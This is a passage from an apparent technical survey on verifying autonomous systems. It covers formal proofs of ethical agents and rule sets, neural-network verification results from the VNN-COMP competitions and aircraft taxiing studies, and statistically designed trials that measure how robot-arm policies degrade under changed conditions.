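*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proves that the agent ETHAN chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". This means that if ETHAN breaks a rule, every other available plan is at least as bad according to its ranking and its information.

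This is a strong result about the choice, but its value depends on the planner's labels. ETHAN's labels show whether a plan risks a violation, but not how likely or severe the violation would be. If the planner labels turning right with "collision with people", a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone counts as much as near certainty. Whoever programs the planner therefore has to decide how small a risk to ignore, and the proof doesn't cover that decision. The 2013 prototype used planners hard-coded for each scenario. Some researchers represent risk by degrees instead. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) combines fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with Petri nets, mathematical models of processes that engineers can check formally.

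### Robots that predict harm

A robot can also predict the harm each action would cause. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* examines a "consequence engine", a component that simulates every available action before the robot moves. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine permits any safe action. Otherwise it permits only the actions that are least bad for the human, even if the robot has to bump into the human to prevent a fall into a hole.

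Alan Winfield and colleagues had already tested the engine on small wheeled robots, with other robots standing in for humans. The robot saved a single "human" heading for the hole every time. When two were heading for it, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

The researchers rebuilt the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Using AJPF, the researchers proved that the robot always reached its target. They couldn't prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. A second model checker, which calculates probabilities, showed that one human never fell in and the other fell in 71.9% of the time. The competence requirement was proved but the ethical outcome was not, which reverses the usual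 expectation. The robot's task was easy because it could reach almost any square of this small world in a single move, while the rescue depended on where everyone stood.

The researchers did prove a weaker ethical requirement: if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never believe that this human has fallen into the hole. They then tested the engine without an environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any, all or none of four bad outcomes, and AJPF explored all 65,536 (2^16) combinations. The engine selected an action that would leave a human in the hole only if all the other actions would too.

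That result holds for any world the engine might face, but it concerns one action at a time. The engine can't reject an action for leaving only bad options afterwards, and it can't treat the same outcome differently in different circumstances. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work on the second limitation by Ghosh and Smith, who classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, allow for changes in the surroundings, and apply model checking to a drone example.

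Bremner and colleagues put a similar engine into a NAO, a small humanoid robot, and enabled it to propose rescues. A second NAO played a human walking towards a dangerous object. If every action that the robot's ordinary software suggested would leave the human too close to danger, the ethical layer generated three points at which the robot could step into the human's path. The ethical code was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival. The researchers chose these laws because they needed a familiar set of ranked rules, but did not endorse them.

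They checked three properties, one for each law. The second, for example, is that the robot chooses an option further from its commanded goal only if the alternative would put the human in more danger. With two options, the program had 1,192 states, and each property took between 43 and 52 seconds to check on a desktop computer. With three options, the researchers stopped the check after a week.

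In the three-option case, the checker had tried many impossible combinations, in which option A was better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. When the researchers excluded these cycles, they verified all three properties. The model now had 1,708,076 states, and each property took between 64 and 76 hours to verify. Adding the third option had multiplied the number of states by about 1,400, even with fewer inputs allowed.

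Excluding circles also made the requirement "the robot eventually selects an option" hold. It had failed at first because the program, given a circle, finds no best option and does nothing. The researchers gave informal arguments about distances and movement to support the assumption that circles don't occur, but they didn't prove it with the model checker.

These proofs still leave a gap between the model and the robot. The robot ran Python code, and AJPF checked an automatic translation of the relevant part into another form. In the rescue experiments the robot compared five options (two objects and three interception points), but the largest check covered three. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three options. Nobody checked the properties for five options, though they probably hold because they compare options in pairs.

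### Correct implementation and correct rules

A proof that a robot follows its rules doesn't show that they are the right rules. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish two kinds of properties that engineers might prove. Some establish that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, usually by showing that it always picks the least bad option according to that theory. Others establish that the chosen rules are correct, by describing a situation with a known right answer and checking that the system gives it. This distinction roughly matches the one between verification and validation.

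Dennis and Fisher argue that it is not enough for the people affected to read the rules and approve them. They illustrate this with a fault in their own system, a smart-home program that controls the lights and can tell people to evacuate. The program followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one, even if the good outweighs the bad.

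The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. Then they considered a fire at night:

1. People can leave the house only if they can see.
2. They can see only if the lights are on.
3. The lights being on is a bad effect, though a small one.
4. That bad effect is a means to the good effect of safety, so the principle forbids it.

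The home therefore refused to carry out the evacuation. Adding up the values would have given 9 in favour of it. Each line of the model looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. The developers couldn't agree on how to fix it. They have since moved towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, rather than a means to anyone's safety.

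A proof that the program implements the principle of double effect would have succeeded here despite the fault, which shows up only when the program is checked against a requirement such as "if there is a fire, evacuate, whatever the time of day". Dennis and Fisher apply the same kind of check to ETHAN in a forced landing. The possible landing places are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field containing people. The model checker tries different combinations of these and confirms that, for example, the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available.

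The 2013 ETHAN paper contains an example of what such checks might catch. In the text, collision with a manned aircraft has rank 4, the most serious, but the printed program gives it rank 1 and damage to the drone rank 4. This is probably a misprint, since the researchers report that ETHAN turned left. An agent that used the printed ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it always follows its ranking would still succeed.

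Scenario checks are limited because somebody has to think of each scenario and know the right answer. A home that passes the fire test might still behave badly in a flood.

### Conflicts and gaps in the rules

Researchers have recently tried to find faults in a set of rules before anyone builds the machine. Much of this work uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), each SLEEC rule consists of a default rule, optionally followed by exceptions. The rules govern how a system responds to particular circumstances, not its overall goals.

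*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a formal language whose rules have the form "when this happens, then do that", with "unless" for exceptions. Under one rule, a system that adapts its behaviour must explain the change within two minutes.

Two such rules conflict if some feasible situation triggers both and they require incompatible responses. For example, the taxi can't obey both "when a school bus puts out its stop arm, stay behind it" and "when an ambulance approaches from behind, clear the way" if the only free space is beyond the bus. In the 2026 paper's medical example, the assessed risk to a user's health is high, but the user asks a monitoring system to stop tracking their vital signs, asks for privacy and doesn't consent to the system alerting anyone. One rule then requires a response that another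 forbids.

Because the rules are formal, software can search for situations in which they conflict. It can't decide whether, for example, privacy or health should take priority. People have to make that decision and write it in as an exception, and each new exception may conflict with another rule.

Gaps are a different problem, because a rule can seem reasonable and still fail to cover some people. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) discusses ALMI, an assistive robot with rules about mealtimes, smoke alarms and falls. To protect the user's autonomy, its rule on calling the emergency services after a fall required the user's assent. The rule needed revision because an unresponsive person can't give assent and so could have been left without help.

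### What the proofs take as given

All of these proofs cover only the reasoning that follows perception. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey found that the case studies of systems like ETHAN either used very simple methods of gathering evidence or had someone supply the facts in suitable form. In Bremner and colleagues' experiments, four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second, and the experimenters designated which object was dangerous. A driverless taxi has to locate objects without such markers and determine for itself which ones are dangerous.

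Even with such good information, the NAO sometimes misjudged walking times and ended up approaching the "human" from the side instead of head-on. The rescue still worked because the robot revised its plan about once a second. The researchers had also left room for errors by setting the danger threshold at 1.5 metres, although danger began at 1 metre. Frequent replanning and a safety margin are sensible, but only experiments can show whether they are enough. The ethical result in the experiment therefore depended on how competently the robot predicted movement.

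Disagreement about the rules also limits the proofs. In the best-known version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Dennis and Fisher note that people don't agree on the right answer to many such cases, so there is nothing definite to verify against. People can disagree about modest rules too. ETHAN ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as worse than a collision with a person on the ground, and someone could reasonably object. Engineers can accommodate the objection by changing the ranking and running the checker again. But a strict ranking can't express every moral view. The slightest violation of a higher rule outweighs any number of violations of a lower one, whereas many people would accept a tiny risk of a bruise to avoid wrecking a house.

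Systems that learn ethical preferences can represent such trade-offs. GenEth, which Dennis and Fisher describe in their survey, learns from the judgements of professional ethicists. Like the system in the previous section that learns from dilemmas, it compares two actions by their scores on ethical features. The learned principle divides the possible score differences into regions and gives the preferred action for each. A version for a care robot has 13 regions. Because inequalities define the regions, an engineer can read the principle and, at least in theory, check it by the same methods as a handwritten rule.

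That option isn't available if the preferences exist only as numbers inside a neural network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, says that symbolic methods are often easier to verify but that learned ones typically scale better. Dennis and Fisher suggest a compromise for systems that adapt to their users. The system would learn an order of values or a set of rules, write it in symbolic form, and recheck it against standard scenarios. The system would also report any conflict between a user's preferences and standard ethics. A short list of scenarios might be quick to check, but a proof that takes three days, like the one for three options, is too slow to repeat whenever the preferences change.

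In the ALMI work, developers use the rules to label training situations as satisfying or violating them, and the same rules then act as guardrails while the robot operates. Training alone gives no guarantee, so any guarantee must come from the guardrails, which again depend on the robot detecting that someone has fallen.

If a neural network makes the ethical choice directly, engineers can still write a symbolic approximation of the network and prove properties of the approximation. The proof applies to the network only where the two agree. Engineers must estimate how often they agree by testing representative cases, as they would to estimate the success rate of a pedestrian detector.

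## Formal proofs about neural networks

The model checkers in the previous section examined symbolic agents and took the output of perception as given. Engineers can also prove things about a neural network. Once training ends, a network is a fixed mathematical function f, and a typical proof about it has the form

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y.

Someone has to specify the input set X and the output set, usually as ranges for the inputs and inequalities for the outputs. The proof then covers every input in X, including those nobody would think to test.

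### Bounding a network's output

Many of the networks that researchers verify consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Consider a tiny network that decides how hard a taxi should brake. Its input x measures urgency on a scale from 0 to 2, and its output y should always lie between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). It has two neurons:

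h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x)

h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x − 1)

y = h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>

The simplest way to bound y is to push the whole interval of inputs through the network, one step at a time:

1. x lies between 0 and 2, so h<sub>1</sub> also lies between 0 and 2.
2. x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h<sub>2</sub> lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

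These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The lower bound combines h<sub>1</sub> = 0, which only happens at x = 0, with h<sub>2</sub> = 1, which only happens at x = 2. The method doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x. In a deep network, it computes each layer's bounds from the loose bounds of the previous layer, so the bounds tend to get looser with each layer.

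Splitting into cases removes the slack. The first neuron is never off in this range, so only the second needs to be split. It is off when x is at most 1 and on when x is at least 1. If it is off, y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. If it is on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output is therefore always between 0 and 1, which completes the proof.

The difficulty is the number of cases, which doubles with every neuron that could be on or off. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

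A method that needs less computation bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. In the example, h<sub>2</sub> is never above x/2 and never below x − 1. So y is at least x/2 and at most 1, which proves the requirement without splitting. The choice of lines matters. The lower line h<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0 is also correct, but with it the upper bound on y would still be 2. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best-performing tools combine such lines with splitting. The winning tool searches for good lines and splits the cases that the lines cannot decide.

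### Collision-avoidance networks

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible turn advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Researchers check these networks for ten properties. For example, a property might require that the network never advise flying straight on when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the original work, checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The property held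 in 139 cases and failed in 47.

For each failure, the tool returns five input numbers that make the network violate the property, and anyone can run the network to confirm it. A quarter of the cases failed, but each case pairs a network with a property, so a single property that many networks violate could account for much of that total. Whether a wrong advisory leads to a collision also depends on what both aircraft do next, which the property doesn't cover. In 2026 the competition added 50 more questions, called "monotonic" ACAS Xu, and all 50 had counterexamples. The name presumably means that an output should only rise, or only fall, as some input increases.

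Proofs are powerful here because the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distances, angles and speeds. Ranges of these quantities describe a real region of airspace, and a proof covers every encounter in that region, including those between test points, where testing could miss a collapse in performance.

### The 2026 competition

ACAS Xu is one of the smaller benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tools run on rented computers of equal cost. A tool solves a question by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each question, such as 20 seconds for some sentence classifiers and eight minutes for some traffic-sign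 networks. A whole benchmark may take at most six hours.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. For 1,182 of the solved questions, the answer was a counterexample. The 94% depends on the choice of benchmarks, so it does not measure how much of what engineers need can now be proved. Nearly a third of the questions concern two tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and without them the share falls to 91%. The participants also vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track.

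The winner's results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

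The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. In some of the VGG16 questions, only one pixel can change, which makes them easier than the size of the network suggests. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, so they are hard to verify even after the benchmark's designers have shrunk them.

The traffic-sign results matter most for driverless cars. Two of the three networks read more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark takes three images for each network and asks whether changes to the pixel values, at five different sizes, can alter the reading. The winner never managed to prove that they can't, and in 36 of the 45 cases it found a change that does. A good average score thus told engineers very little about what happens right next to the test images. (These networks use weights of only +1 and −1 in most places, to save computing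 power, so others may do better.)

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in every colour value, labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network would still give the correct label after any such change. A network of the same type, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35.5%.

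Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, was penalised for 94 incorrect answers, and the winner for one. ACT reported that it had proved all 200 transformer questions, while the winner could prove only 123. This may be real progress, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose tools that report false properties as proved, because they removed most images with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written by an AI model under a person's direction ("vibe coding") and received no penalties. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce a proof with each positive answer, so that users don't have to trust the tool.

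Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round at every step. A property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may therefore fail when the network runs in a car.

### A network that steers an aircraft

A proof about one output of a network doesn't show what the whole machine will do. Some errors are harmless. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes tests of two networks that made different errors in judging an aircraft's position. Both steered satisfactorily in simulation because the controller was robust. Other errors build up over many steps, so engineers have to analyse the network together with the controller and the vehicle.

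Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

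Nobody has a formula for the image that the camera will take at a given position, because light and weather change it. The researchers therefore replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted its answers. For the heading, the results were:

| True heading | Estimate: left | Estimate: straight | Estimate: right |
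|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the position. A probabilistic model checker then combined both tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculated how likely the aircraft is to break each limit within a given number of steps.

The published model is simple enough to work out the first two steps by hand:

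1. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. It should go straight on, but errors in the estimates make the controller steer right with probability 0.266.
2. The aircraft is now to the right of the centreline and pointing right. The controller should steer left, but further errors make it steer right again with probability 0.037.
3. The second right turn takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. The probability of this sequence is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

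A 1% chance of failure after two decisions probably exaggerates the danger, because the model has only three headings and any two right turns in a row from straight ahead exceed the limit.

The resulting guarantee is a probability and depends on the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the 11,108 images are a representative, independent sample and that operating conditions stay the same. Their model also draws a new error at every step, as if glare that misled the network in one image were gone by the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) improves on this by building separate tables for bright and dark images, so the lighting can stay the same throughout a run.

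The zero in the table is also uncertain. TaxiNet did not output "right" for any of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700 (at 95% confidence). The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data, and with a two-hour limit the calculation only worked for runs of up to four steps.

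### Working out what the network must do

Another approach leaves the network out and calculates what its estimates would have to be for the system to be safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to the same taxiing system. The network's estimates can take any value, and a program works out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft within both limits. The result is the weakest sufficient condition for safety, meaning that the aircraft in the model is safe if and only if the estimates meet it.

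Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and pointing right. With three positions and three headings, the network could give nine different estimates, and three of them are acceptable:

- right of the centreline, pointing right
- right of the centreline, pointing straight
- on the centreline, pointing right

The last two are wrong but harmless, because the controller responds to all three by steering left. The condition is therefore weaker than requiring accuracy, and developers can use it as a requirement for a perception network, derived from what the aircraft has to do. It also stays small. With 101 positions, the version that refers only to the network's estimates has 301 states, and the program found it in about 82 seconds.

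The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and TaxiNet always meet the condition, so they suggest using the condition as a runtime monitor instead. Since the aircraft doesn't know its true position, the monitor has to use the stricter version of the condition, which relies on estimates alone. A model checker confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks either limit. But as the run gets longer, the probability that the estimates violate the condition at some point approaches 1, even for the more accurate of the two networks compared, so the monitor eventually has to step in. The proof therefore establishes that the aircraft stays within both limits, but not that it ever reaches the runway.

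### The specification gap

For camera networks, engineers usually can't even state what they would like to prove. What they can state is that small changes to a particular image don't change its label. If a is the image and ε a small number, the property is

for every image x with |x<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε for all i, label(x) = label(a)

where x<sub>i</sub> and a<sub>i</sub> are the colour values of the pixels. This is called local robustness, and most of the image questions in the competition are of this kind.

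Such a proof covers an enormous number of images and yet very little of the world. VGG16 takes 150,528 colour values. If each may go up or down by one step, there are 3<sup>150,528</sup> possible images, a number with more than 70,000 digits. To a person they would all look the same, and none of them shows the bus from a metre further away. One competition benchmark does deal with camera movement, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre. (The winner proved 93 of its 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.)

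Local robustness also doesn't mean that the label is right. A network may be provably stable and still mistake a school bus for a lorry. Stability isn't always desirable. From far away, the bus's stop arm may fill only a few pixels, and a network whose answer provably never depends on those pixels can't detect the arm.

The requirement that a city cares about is closer to this:

for every image x that shows a stopped school bus with its arm out, label(x) = "stopped bus"

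To check a property involving a stopped school bus with its arm out, a verifier would need that description written as a condition on pixel values. Nobody knows how to write that condition. Anyone who did would already have a perfect detector for such buses and wouldn't need the network to detect them. Leahy and colleagues describe the same difficulty for whole systems, where it isn't clear how to verify that a machine's internal picture of its surroundings is accurate.

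Researchers can partly get around the problem by using another network to generate the images. In one competition benchmark, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has only five inputs: the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. Engineers can then specify that the estimate must stay close to the requested distance. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved eight of 21 such properties and found counterexamples to 12.

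One could do the same for school buses, with a generator that draws them in different weather and from different angles. A proof would then cover every bus that the generator can draw. Again, nobody can write a formula for whether it can draw every bus that the taxi will meet.

### What the proofs add to a claim of competence

When a network's inputs are a few physical quantities, a proof can permanently establish part of the system's performance envelope. If a collision-avoidance network provably gives acceptable advice throughout a region of airspace, bad advice can't cause failures there, as long as the sensor readings are correct. This is a proof about competence, and for such networks it is no harder to obtain than a proof about ethics.

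Formal proofs can also cover some ethical requirements. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language that the competition introduced in 2026, can express properties that compare several uses of a network. Suppose a taxi company uses a network to rank ride requests by time, distance and district. An engineer could try to prove that two requests that differ only in district always get the same rank. A halting monitor can't enforce such a rule. The proof wouldn't rule out discrimination through distance if people in one district live further from the depot. For both competence and ethics, whether a proof is possible depends on whether someone can describe the relevant inputs.

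Formal proofs contribute much less for a camera network that detects school buses. A proof of local robustness shows that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's answer. The share of test images with such a proof is itself a statistic that depends on how testers chose the images. None of these proofs puts an upper limit on how often the network misses a stopped bus in the street. To measure that, testers have to show the network many stopped buses and count the misses.

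## Controlled trials that measure how performance degrades

The most direct way to find out how often a system succeeds under given conditions is to create those conditions, run the system many times and count the successes. This works for rules as well as tasks. To test the school-bus rule, engineers could park a bus on a closed road with its stop arm out, vary the lighting, and count how often the taxi drives past.

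The experiments in this section use robot arms, which can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone, especially in simulation. A learned policy, the component that turns sensor readings into actions, controls each arm. Most of the policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

### Designing a trial

Many researchers test such policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. The best open models succeed in 93–98% of runs. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are almost identical to the training tasks. The instructions, objects and goals are the same, and the objects start in slightly different places. A score on LIBERO is therefore close to a measurement of p(x), the probability of success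 under conditions x, at a single point. To map the envelope, researchers have to move away from that point:

1. They list factors that might matter, such as camera angle, lighting and the arm's starting position.
2. They choose several levels for each factor, from barely noticeable to severe.
3. They change one factor at a time and keep everything else fixed.
4. They change several factors together.
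5. They run the policy many times in each condition, if possible from the same starting states, so that an easier start can't explain a better result.
6. They report each success rate with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are compatible with the result.

### How much 20 trials can tell

Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. One standard method for calculating the interval is Wilson's formula, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) writes out:

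(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The calculation goes as follows:

1. p̂ = 18/20 = 0.9, and z² = 3.84.
2. The centre of the interval is (0.9 + 0.096) / 1.192 = 0.836.
3. The distance from the centre to each end is 1.96 × √(0.0045 + 0.0024) / 1.192 = 0.137.
4. The interval runs from 0.699 to 0.972, or about 70% to 97%.

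These trials are not enough to determine whether the policy meets a required rate of 90%. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would give an interval of 77% to 103%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends Wilson's formula or an exact method for rates near 0 or 1, where the rates of competent systems should be.

A short series of trials is weak evidence of reliability, even if every trial succeeds. By the exact method, 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the true success rate is at least 83.2%, because a policy with that rate would still succeed 20 times in a row 2.5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 99%, testers need about 300 trials without a failure in each condition they want to include in the envelope.

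Comparing two policies also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy. Researchers often run far fewer. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) discusses an example in which one policy scores 18 points higher than another over 20 trials each, but the higher-scoring policy still has a more than one in ten chance of being the worse one. The same paper criticises RoboArena, a comparison of robot policies at seven institutions, for reporting thousands of runs without confidence intervals.

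Better designs reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. *Mulligan* (2026) tests competing policies from the same 50 starting states, none of which it used to collect training data, and its statistical test counts the states from which only one policy succeeds. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) measures more than success or failure and uses sequential tests, which stop once the evidence is strong enough. These designs help less with showing that a single policy fails less than 1% of the time, because a long run without failures contains no partial results to use.

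### Why performance can collapse

Nonlinear degradation, a drop in performance out of proportion to the change in conditions, can arise in several ways.

Small errors compound in long tasks. If a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the task's success rate is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%. If poor light lowers the success rate per step by four points, to 95%, the task's success rate falls by more than fifty points, to about 8%. These figures apply only if the robot can't recover from a failed step. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it would complete the task 88% of the time in poor light.

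In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the robot's hardware and set-up. At the middle level of severity, every policy tested on all four LIBERO suites did worse on the suite of long tasks than on the other three, by 5 to 18 points. This is only weak evidence for compounding, because long tasks may be harder for other reasons too.

A threshold can turn a gradual loss of signal into a sharp drop in detection. Suppose a network scores each image for signs of a stop arm, and the taxi stops if the score is above 0.5. In light rain the average score is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between images, so the network detects the arm in about 98% of them. In heavier rain the average falls to 0.5, and the network detects the arm in half the images. If the average falls to 0.4, a third lower than in light rain, it detects the arm in only 2%.

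Physical tasks have thresholds as well, since a gripper either closes on an object or misses it. Zhou and colleagues moved objects away from their usual positions and found that two policies, OpenVLA and π<sub>0</sub>, stopped succeeding once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units. A newer policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>, kept succeeding until about 0.4. The arm often reached for where the object had been during training. An arm that does this succeeds only if the object is still between its fingers.

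A policy's own mistakes can also lead it into states that its training data don't cover. Many policies learn by imitating people who operate the robot remotely. Skilled operators make few mistakes, so the data contain few examples of recovery. If a policy has a 1% chance of an error at each step and stays off course after the first one, it spends on average about 11 steps off course in a 50-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. Doubling the task's length therefore more than triples the time off course. If the policy recovered from each error at the next step, the averages would be half a step and one step.

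Cui and colleagues miscalibrated a robot arm so that it moved in slightly the wrong direction. Of the eight policies tested on all four suites, X-VLA still succeeded in 96.8% of runs, compared with 97.6% normally, while the others succeeded in between 46% and 78%. This may be because X-VLA outputs the position that the hand should reach, so the arm can keep correcting the remaining error. If a policy outputs relative movements such as "two centimetres left", the errors can accumulate. Cui and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, which seems right because it rests largely on one policy.

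### Changing several factors at once

Factors can also interact. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy called OpenVLA-OFT with one or two factors changed at a time, recording success rates over 2,000 trials. The policy succeeded in 85.75% of trials with a new background and 57.30% with a new camera position. If the two changes acted independently, it would succeed in about 49% of trials with both (0.8575 × 0.5730), but it succeeded in 37.70%.

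For all 15 pairs of factors, the success rate with both factors changed was lower than the product of the rates with each changed alone, although sometimes only slightly. Changing the object layout and lighting together, for example, gave a success rate of 57.2%, compared with a product of 58.9%. Fei and colleagues found a statistically significant interaction for 12 of the 15 pairs. Estimates of a policy's performance in combined conditions based on single-factor trials would usually have been too optimistic.

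Averages can also hide interactions between factors. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, changed six factors, first separately and then all together, using the same 400 combinations of task and starting state each time. This let them identify emergent failures, where the policy succeeds under each change separately but fails under all six together, and compensated successes, where it fails under at least one single change but succeeds under all six.

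For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, 13.5% of cases were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. Because these nearly cancelled, the overall success rate almost equalled the share of cases in which the policy had passed all six separate tests, even though more than a quarter of individual outcomes differed from what those tests predicted. Another policy, VLA-JEPA, failed in 13% of cases when all six factors changed mildly. Three quarters of those failures were emergent, so testing one factor at a time would not have revealed them.

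Some of these reversals may be luck, because three of the six policies act partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the trials for those three and got similar rates of both kinds of reversal, but pure chance would also give similar rates each time. OpenVLA-OFT isn't one of the three, so randomness in the policy doesn't explain its results. Compensated successes probably happen near the edge of the envelope, where tiny differences in movement determine whether a grasp works.

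### Gradual and abrupt decline

In the 2025 tests, high scores on the standard benchmark were a poor predictor of performance under other conditions. Fei and colleagues tested ten policies while varying seven factors. UniVLA's score fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved, and π<sub>0</sub>'s fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell from 97.1% to 37.2% with a new starting position, but only to 92.4% with a new background. UniVLA's score also fell to 25.3% when the researchers degraded its camera images, for example with blur or simulated fog.

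Newer policies do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the LIBERO-Plus tasks without extra training. The best comparable score in 2025 was 69.6%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy. Weak points differ between policies, and this one scores 96.2% when the arm starts in a new position but only 60.9% when the camera moves.

These averages don't reveal the shape of the decline. LIBERO-Plus has five difficulty levels, but its designers assigned them by counting how many of four policies solved each task, so success has to fall from level to level. To see the shape, researchers need levels that measure the physical change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven policies under 22 kinds of change at three strengths, with 200 runs for each policy, change and strength. The table gives the share of its normal success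 rate that a policy kept:

| Change | Policy | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | π<sub>0.5</sub> | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur | OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |
| Distracting clauses in the instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5% | near 0% | near 0% |

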